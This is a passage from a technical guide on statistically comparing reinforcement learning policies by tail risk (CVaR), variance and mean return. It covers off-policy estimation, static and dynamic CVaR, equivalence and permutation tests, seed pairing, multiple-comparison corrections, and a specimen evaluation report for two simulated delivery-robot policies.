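The new policy has the same mean return and is much less risky, and the evaluator found this out without running it.

In a real log, the estimated probabilities rarely total exactly one, and they can exceed it. Huang and colleagues describe correcting this by dividing by the sum of the weights or capping the total at one, though either can introduce some bias. Their doubly robust estimator starts from a model that predicts the outcome distribution for each action, then uses the weighted log to correct the model's errors. If the old policy's probabilities are known, the estimated distribution stays unbiased even when the model is wrong, and a good model makes the estimate more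 precise.

They also prove error bounds that hold for all of these measures at once, so an evaluator can look at several without a further correction. But the bounds are wide. For returns between 0 and 100, 10,000 logged episodes and the weights in this example, the tighter of their two 95% bounds allows an error of up to 72 points in the CVaR at 10%.

The method also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because the log contains no information about them.

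Longer episodes cause a more serious problem because an episode's weight is the product of its decisions' weights. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each decision then has a weight of 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04. For an episode with T decisions, the average squared weight is 1.04 to the power T.

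| Decisions per episode | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 962 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 676 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 141 |
| 100 | 83 million | 20 |

*Effective sample sizes are large-sample approximations.*

With 100 decisions, 1,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about 20, even though the two policies are quite similar. In this case a low effective sample size does indicate a poor estimate, because the large weights don't fall mainly on the bad episodes. For robots that make hundreds of decisions per episode, running the new policy in the simulator is usually better. Changing only the starting condition avoids the problem, since each episode then has a single weight. He and colleagues changed the ground at every step in their walking test, so they had to multiply weights, and they stopped favouring risky terrain when the accumulated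 weight passed a limit.

### Reading risk from the training algorithm

Distributional reinforcement learning algorithms predict the whole distribution of future returns or costs, not just its mean. Even a perfect prediction may describe a different quantity from the one an evaluation measures, so reading the CVaR from it is not a safe substitute for the evaluation.

One reason is that discounting nearly removes late costs from the prediction. If a robot exceeds its speed limit on the last 40 of an episode's 1,000 steps, at a cost of 1 each, the true cost is 40, but the predicted cost at the start is 0.002 with a discount factor of 0.99.

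The prediction also applies to only one starting situation, so the evaluator has to combine the predicted distributions in their true proportions before taking the tail, as with B's episodes on wet and dry floors.

A real prediction also has errors, which may be largest in the tail because training includes few examples of it. The prediction may also describe the policy as it behaved during training, with extra random actions. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC algorithm penalised a high predicted tail cost and still produced policies with CVaRs far over budget on navigation tasks. This is only indirect evidence against the shortcut, because the results don't show how far the predictions were from the actual costs.

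An evaluator can test the predictions on new episodes. If the algorithm predicts the 10% quantile of the discounted return from each starting situation, about 10% of the discounted returns should fall below the predicted values, although ties, as in policy B, can change that share. A prediction that passes this test still describes discounted return, not undiscounted cost, and passing gives little information about how bad the returns in the tail are. It is safer to use the predictions to choose which scenarios to sample more often, because the importance weights then correct for the predictions' errors.

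### CVaR of the episode and CVaR at every step

Some algorithms apply CVaR at every step (dynamic CVaR) instead of to the episode total (static CVaR). According to *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025), work on CVaR in distributional reinforcement learning generally focuses on the dynamic version. Dynamic CVaR is convenient for training because the best action depends only on the current situation, whereas with static CVaR it may also depend on the rewards received so far.

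The two can differ greatly. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of costing 1, and α is 10%. The total cost is 2 in 1% of episodes, 1 in 18% and zero in 81%. The worst tenth therefore contains all of the episodes that cost 2 and some that cost 1, so the static CVaR is

(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.10 = 1.1

The dynamic version starts at the last step. The worst tenth of that step's outcomes all cost 1, so its CVaR is 1. The calculation then treats this 1 as the certain cost of the future. From the first step, the total is then either 1 or 2, and the worst tenth of these outcomes are all 2, so the dynamic CVaR is 2, even though only one episode in 100 costs that much.

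The difference grows with episode length. With ten such steps, the static CVaR is about 2.8, while the dynamic CVaR is 10, a cost that occurs once in ten billion episodes.

Mead and colleagues warn that dynamic CVaR is hard to interpret and can make policies too cautious or too optimistic. Majumdar and Pavone's example of time consistency shows the optimistic case, where the step-by-step value is zero but the static CVaR, computed over the whole episode, is 5. Dynamic CVaR is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on static CVaR, so an evaluator can't use it to check a limit on an episode's total cost.

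## Comparing the policies and choosing one

A comparison between two or more policies takes six steps:

1. Write down the plan before running any episodes.
2. Show that the mean returns are similar.
3. Estimate the differences in CVaR and variance, with intervals.
4. Allow for the number of policies in the comparison.
5. Check that each policy does its task, then choose by a rule fixed in advance.
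6. Run fresh episodes of the chosen policy.

The plan should state the tail fraction α, the number of episodes, how the simulator picks starting situations, and the largest difference in mean return that still counts as similar. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn that the usual bounds fail if an evaluator keeps running episodes until enough of them turn out well. For example, someone who runs policy B until it completes 20 good deliveries in a row will eventually see such a run, and those 20 episodes have an estimated CVaR of 94. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can use confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

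### Showing that the means are similar

An ordinary significance test can show that two means differ, but a nonsignificant result does not show that they are similar. With 20 episodes each of policies A and B, the 95% interval for the difference in means is about ±15. If the true difference were 10, the test would fail to detect it about three times in four.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator states a tolerated difference and concludes that the means are similar only if the whole interval for their difference lies within it. With n independent episodes of each policy, the 95% interval is

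(m_A − m_B) ± 1.96 × √( (s_A² + s_B²) / n )

where m is the average return and s² the sample variance. For A and B, an interval of ±5 needs 1.96² × (900 + 304) / 5², or about 185 episodes of each policy.

The tolerated difference has to be larger than 5 for this to be useful, because an interval of ±5 fits inside a tolerance of 5 only if the two measured averages are exactly equal. With a tolerance of 10 and 185 episodes, two policies with equal true means pass about 95% of the time. Keeping that chance takes about 740 episodes at a tolerance of 5, and 4,600 at a tolerance of 2. If the true difference equals the tolerance, the policies pass only about 2.5% of the time. Many equivalence tests use a 90% interval instead, which needs fewer episodes but raises that error rate to 5%.

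The tolerance for differences in the mean should also be small compared with the tail difference that matters. Adding the same number of points to every episode raises the mean and the CVaR equally, so an evaluator who ignores a difference of 10 in the mean could be ignoring more than the 6 points that separate the 10% CVaRs of A and B.

### Estimating the differences in CVaR and variance

If the episodes of the two policies are independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The table shows the results for A and B with 200 episodes each.

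| | True difference, A minus B | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Variance | 596 | 89 | 174 |
| CVaR at 10% | 6 | 12.3 | 24 |

These episodes are easily enough to show that A has the larger variance, but not enough to show which policy has the better CVaR. This is not a reason to choose by variance, because the policy with the lower variance here has the worse tail.

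The bootstrap can produce the same intervals. The evaluator resamples each policy's episodes separately, calculates the difference between their CVaRs, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap can't account for failures that are missing from the samples.

A safer but more demanding method is to compare bounds on each policy's performance. In their 2024 paper, Vincent and colleagues compared the success rates of RT-2 and VC-1, two policies that control a robot arm from camera images. They calculated a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence. In all three test settings, RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound, which showed that RT-2 was better. They prefer this to standard tests of a difference because the bounds also show how well each policy performs, while the difference between two poor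 policies can be as large as that between two good ones.

The same method works for CVaR, but it can require a very large number of episodes. If the worst possible return is 0 and the samples are typical, separating A from B with Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds would take about 100,000 episodes of each policy at α = 10%, and about 6,800 at α = 5%, where the true CVaRs are 60 and 14.

### Running both policies under the same random conditions

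If two policies face the same starting situations and the same random events, neither can look better because it had easier episodes. The evaluator gives episode 1 of both policies the same random seed, does the same for episode 2, and so on, then analyses the difference within each pair. For the mean, the variance of that difference is

Var(R_A − R_B) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2 Cov(R_A, R_B)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two returns tend to be high or low together.

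Pairing is most useful for policies that fail for the same reasons. Suppose engineers modify B so that it drops its load on only four out of five wet floors. The failure rate falls from 5% to 4%, and the CVaR at 10% rises by 8 points. If each version runs for 100 episodes under separate random conditions, the standard error of this difference is about 23 points. Under shared conditions it is about 8, because the two versions differ only on the wet floors where the old one fails and the new one doesn't. Getting the same precision without pairing would take almost nine times as many episodes.

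Pairing gives little or no gain for A and B. A's return depends on traffic and B's on the floor. If these are unrelated, the covariance is zero and pairing doesn't change the 185 episodes needed for an interval of ±5. If every wet floor coincides with slow traffic, pairing reduces the number to 149, but if every wet floor coincides with fast traffic, the number rises to 222. Pairing doesn't make the CVaR comparison more precise in any case, because A's worst tenth of episodes always returns 60.

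The gain may also fade in long episodes. A shared seed gives both policies the same sequence of random numbers, but the policies soon act differently and reach different places. The simulator might then use the 300th number to determine whether a pedestrian steps in front of one robot and how slippery the floor is under the other. If one policy triggers an extra random event, its later events no longer get the same numbers as the other policy's. Evaluators can limit this by setting conditions such as the layout, the floor and the friction at the start of the episode, and by using a separate random sequence for each source of variation. They should calculate the standard error from the paired differences, so that the interval reflects any remaining gain. A bootstrap must also resample whole pairs.

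Shared seeds are already common. Tetteh and Fleming used the same seed for each numbered evaluation episode every time, and Hou and colleagues ran every policy on the same 20 seeds. However, their main tables list separate averages for each method, which do not use the pairing by seed.

### Permutation tests and what they can show

Chan and colleagues recommend permutation tests for comparing the reliability of algorithms. For two policies on one task, the procedure is:

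1. Calculate the difference between the policies' estimated CVaRs.
2. Put all the returns together and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the difference between the CVaRs of these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the original one.

Chan and colleagues used 10,000 divisions and compared average ranks over several tasks instead of a CVaR on one task, but the logic is the same. If both policies have the same outcome distribution, it doesn't matter which policy produced which return, so the original difference should look like one of the random ones.

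The test therefore checks whether the whole distributions are equal. A small p-value is evidence that they differ somewhere, but they may still have the same CVaR. For example, policy C, introduced earlier, has the same CVaR as A at α = 10%, but it returns 60 in only a tenth of its episodes, whereas A does so in half. There is a 45% chance that C returns 60 fewer than ten times in 100 episodes, in which case its estimated CVaR is slightly higher than A's. The random groups each contain about 30 returns of 60, because A supplies so many, so their CVaRs are practically always equal. The test therefore rejects with a p-value close to zero whenever the estimated CVaRs of A and C differ. Taking this as evidence that the true CVaRs differ would be wrong in 45% of evaluations, and running more episodes would not help.

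One remedy is to calculate an interval for the difference in CVaR without mixing the two samples. A 95% bootstrap interval that resamples A and C separately would wrongly exclude zero in only about 2.4% of evaluations with 100 episodes. Another remedy is to keep the permutation test but divide the difference by its estimated standard error, both in the original data and in every random split. This works approximately in large samples of continuous outcomes, but not for A and C, because the standard error within the random groups is zero.

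A permutation test is useful for testing whether a change to a policy had any effect on its returns. With paired episodes, the evaluator should swap the two returns within randomly chosen pairs instead of shuffling all the returns together.

Comparing every pair of policies requires a further correction. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so even if there were no real differences, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false positives. Chan and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. They recommend the Holm–Bonferroni method for readers who want to limit the probability of even one false positive. This stricter standard is more suitable when a single false positive could lead to the wrong policy being used.

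### Picking the best of several policies

The policy with the best result in a comparison has usually been partly lucky. Suppose an evaluator tests ten identical copies of policy B, whose true CVaR at 10% is 54, and picks the one with the highest estimate. With 20 episodes each, there is a 99% chance that at least one copy never fails, so the highest estimate is almost always 94. With 100 episodes each, the highest estimate averages 78.

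Confidence bounds have the same problem. Vincent and colleagues (2023) prove that if m policies are evaluated on independent episodes and each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, the best of the m bounds is guaranteed to hold only with probability (1 − δ)^m. For ten policies and 95% bounds, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The guarantee is this low because it covers the worst case, in which all the policies are equally good and the best bound is valid only if all ten bounds are. If the policies' possible costs did not overlap, the same policy would always have the best bound, and that bound would hold with the full 95% confidence. Policies with similar performance are closer to the worst case.

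The Šidák correction restores the guarantee by giving each bound a smaller error rate:

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For ten policies and 95% confidence overall, δ′ is about 0.0051. At α = 10%, this raises the minimum number of episodes per policy from 150 to 264 for Thomas and Learned-Miller's CVaR bound, and from 29 to 51 for the VaR bound. The minimum grows slowly with the number of policies. With 100 policies, the minimum for the CVaR bound would be 379 episodes per policy.

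If the policies share random seeds, their episodes are not independent and the Šidák correction is not guaranteed to work. Vincent and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by m. For ten policies this gives an error rate of 0.005 and a minimum of 265 episodes, so sharing seeds barely increases the number of episodes needed.

They tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain mass and friction. They ran 20 candidate plans 30 times each, picked the one with the lowest bound on its VaR, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The chosen plan's bound was meant to hold with 80% confidence. It held less than 80% of the time without the correction and at least 80% of the time with it.

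Running new episodes of the winner is usually a better use of the budget than correcting every policy's bound. With ten policies and 264 episodes of each, or 2,640 in total, the corrected CVaR bound still puts almost all of its weight on the worst possible cost. The evaluator could instead run 164 episodes of each policy, pick a winner by any method, and run the remaining 1,000 episodes on the winner. A 95% bound from those 1,000 episodes alone needs no correction and puts only 39% of its weight on the worst possible cost.

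The new episodes need new seeds. These episodes estimate how well the winning policy performs, but they don't establish that it is the best of the ten. If it performs poorly and the evaluator tests the runner-up instead, the selection problem returns, so a plan that allows two attempts should use 97.5% confidence for each.

All of this also applies to training runs. A developer who trains one algorithm with ten seeds and keeps the best policy has chosen among ten policies. Repeatedly adjusting a policy and testing it on the same evaluation seeds is also selection, although the number of policies is harder to count.

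### Reading return and tail cost together

A policy can look safe by both CVaR and variance because it does nothing. A robot that never leaves its dock has no collisions and always earns the same return, so the CVaR of its cost and the variance of its return are both zero. In the Goal1 task of Hou and colleagues, WCSAC had the lowest CVaR of all seven algorithms (0.006), but its average return was −0.01, compared with 25.1 for the best algorithm.

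Tetteh and Fleming compare policies at held return, meaning they compare the tail costs of policies with similar mean returns on the same task. They count a tail as controllable at held return if one of the tested policies keeps its CVaR within budget and earns a return comparable to a policy with a larger tail. They set no general tolerance for differences in return, because reward scales differ between tasks. An evaluator can use the tolerated difference from the equivalence test.

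Whether two policies count as having similar mean returns can depend on the chosen tolerance. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's mean return was 12% lower than SAC-Lag's, and its CVaR was zero, compared with 597 for SAC-Lag. Their mean returns count as similar with a 15% tolerance but not with a 10% tolerance. However, SAC-Lag's return had a standard deviation of 2,757 across three training runs, nearly as large as its mean of 3,255, so these runs couldn't establish equivalence under either tolerance.

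When mean returns differ too much to compare the policies on risk alone, the evaluator can still discard any policy that another dominates. One policy dominates another if its mean return is no lower and its CVaR of cost is no higher, and at least one of the two is strictly better. The remaining policies form the non-dominated set. Dominance in this sense is a weaker condition than second-order stochastic dominance, because it considers CVaR at only one tail fraction.

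Four of the seven algorithms on Goal1 are in the non-dominated set:

| Algorithm | Mean return | CVaR of cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.1 | 1.695 |
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.173 |
| CPPO | 17.1 | 0.053 |
| WCSAC | 0.0 | 0.006 |

A policy can be in this set and still be a poor choice. CPO exceeds the cost limit of 0.65, and WCSAC doesn't do the task. BCPPO and CPPO have similar returns. CPPO has the lower measured CVaR, but the standard deviations across training runs are larger than the CVaRs, so the data do not establish which policy has the lower tail risk.

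One policy's averages can also dominate another's by chance. Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six algorithms on five tasks, and BCPPO's averages dominated in 13 of the 30 comparisons. The 95% intervals favoured BCPPO on both return and CVaR in only three of the 30, and they are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

### When a safer tail costs some return

Suppose a third delivery robot, policy D, always takes a slow and safe route and returns 85 every time. Its mean is 5 points below A's, but its CVaR at 10% is 85 instead of 60. Neither policy dominates the other, so the choice depends on how much average return the safer tail is worth. Three kinds of rule can settle it:

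- Set a minimum CVaR and choose the policy with the highest mean among those that meet it. With a minimum of 70, only D qualifies.
- Set the largest acceptable loss in mean return and choose the best CVaR within it. With a limit of 3 points, D is excluded and A is chosen over B.
- Give CVaR a weight w and the mean a weight 1 − w. A scores 90 − 30w and D scores 85, so D is better if w is more than one-sixth.

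A minimum CVaR is suitable when harm must not exceed a set level, such as a legal limit. The evaluator should then check that a confidence bound on CVaR meets the minimum, not just the estimate. Weighting CVaR against average performance is easier to justify when the same people benefit from a better average and bear the worst outcomes. The evaluator should record the chosen rule in the plan, along with the value of the minimum or weight.

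If the means are equivalent, the rule can be simpler:

1. If the interval for the difference in CVaR excludes zero, choose the policy with the better CVaR.
2. If the interval includes zero and contains only differences too small to matter, treat the tails as equal and choose by variance or running cost.
3. If the interval includes zero and also differences that would matter, the comparison is undecided. Run more episodes, or choose the policy with the better guaranteed CVaR and give that as the reason.

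### Policies A and B with 20 and 200 episodes

The next table shows what an evaluator would find when comparing A and B with a tolerated difference in means of 10. A is the safer policy by true CVaR at both tail fractions.

| | 20 episodes each | 200 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the difference in means | about ±15 | about ±4.8 |
| Chance of showing that the means are similar | 0% | 97% |
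| Chance that B has the smaller sample variance | 98% | almost 100% |
| Chance that B looks safer by CVaR at 10% | 36% | 33% |
| Chance that B looks safer by CVaR at 5% | 36% | 3% |

Twenty episodes are too few to show that the two policies have similar means, and if B happens not to fail in any of them, it looks safer than A. The evaluator can therefore conclude almost nothing except that A's returns are more spread out.

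Ten times as many episodes barely improve the comparison at α = 10%. B's estimated CVaR is 94 minus 4 for each failure in 200 episodes, so B wrongly looks safer if it fails at most eight times. It fails ten times on average, but eight times or fewer in 33% of samples. This error rate falls to about 14% with 1,000 episodes and below 1% with 5,000. At α = 5%, the true CVaRs are 46 points apart instead of 6, so 200 episodes are usually enough to rank the policies correctly.

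The evaluator would need about 6,600 episodes of B to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero at α = 10%. The original 200 episodes of A are enough, because A's estimated CVaR is practically certain to be 60. If the evaluator knows that B fails on wet floors and makes half of the simulated floors wet, about 350 weighted episodes of B would be enough.

### A specimen report

The example below uses a typical sample of 200 episodes per policy, in which A returns 60 in half of its episodes and B fails in ten.

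| | Policy A | Policy B | Difference, A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 200 | 200 | |
| Mean return | 90 | 90 | 0 (−4.8 to 4.8) |
| Variance of return | 905 | 306 | 599 (about 420 to 770) |
| CVaR of return at 10% | 60 | 54 | 6 (−18 to 30) |
| Lower bound on CVaR at 10% | 49 | 11 | |
| Worst return observed | 60 (100 times) | 14 (10 times) | |

*The lower bounds use the worst observed return and a worst possible return of 0. Each has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%.*

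The policies' mean returns differ by no more than the tolerated 10, and the evaluator cannot tell from the sample which policy has the better CVaR at 10%. Under the rule for undecided comparisons, the evaluator chooses A because its guaranteed CVaR is higher (49 against 11). The evaluator will run new episodes of A before it is deployed.

Chan and colleagues ask researchers to name the statistical test, its significance threshold and any correction for multiple comparisons. A reader also needs the following information to check or repeat the comparison:

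- **Policies:** how many the evaluator compared, how many training runs produced them, and whether any were discarded earlier.
- **Episodes:** the simulator version, the time limit, the frequencies of the starting situations, and whether the policies chose actions at random.
- **Outcome:** whether it is a return or a cost, whether it is discounted, and what happens when an episode ends early.
- **Tail:** the value of α, whether it means the worst fraction or the confidence level, the reason for choosing it, and how the calculation treats ties.
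- **Plan:** the tolerated difference in means, the number of episodes and the decision rule, with a statement that the evaluator fixed them in advance.
- **Uncertainty:** the method and confidence level of each interval or bound, the worst possible outcome it assumes, and whether the policies shared random seeds.
- **Task performance:** the share of episodes in which each policy completed the task.
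- **Omissions:** serious accidents that the simulator cannot produce.
- **Data:** the return and cost of every episode, so that readers can calculate the CVaR at other tail fractions.
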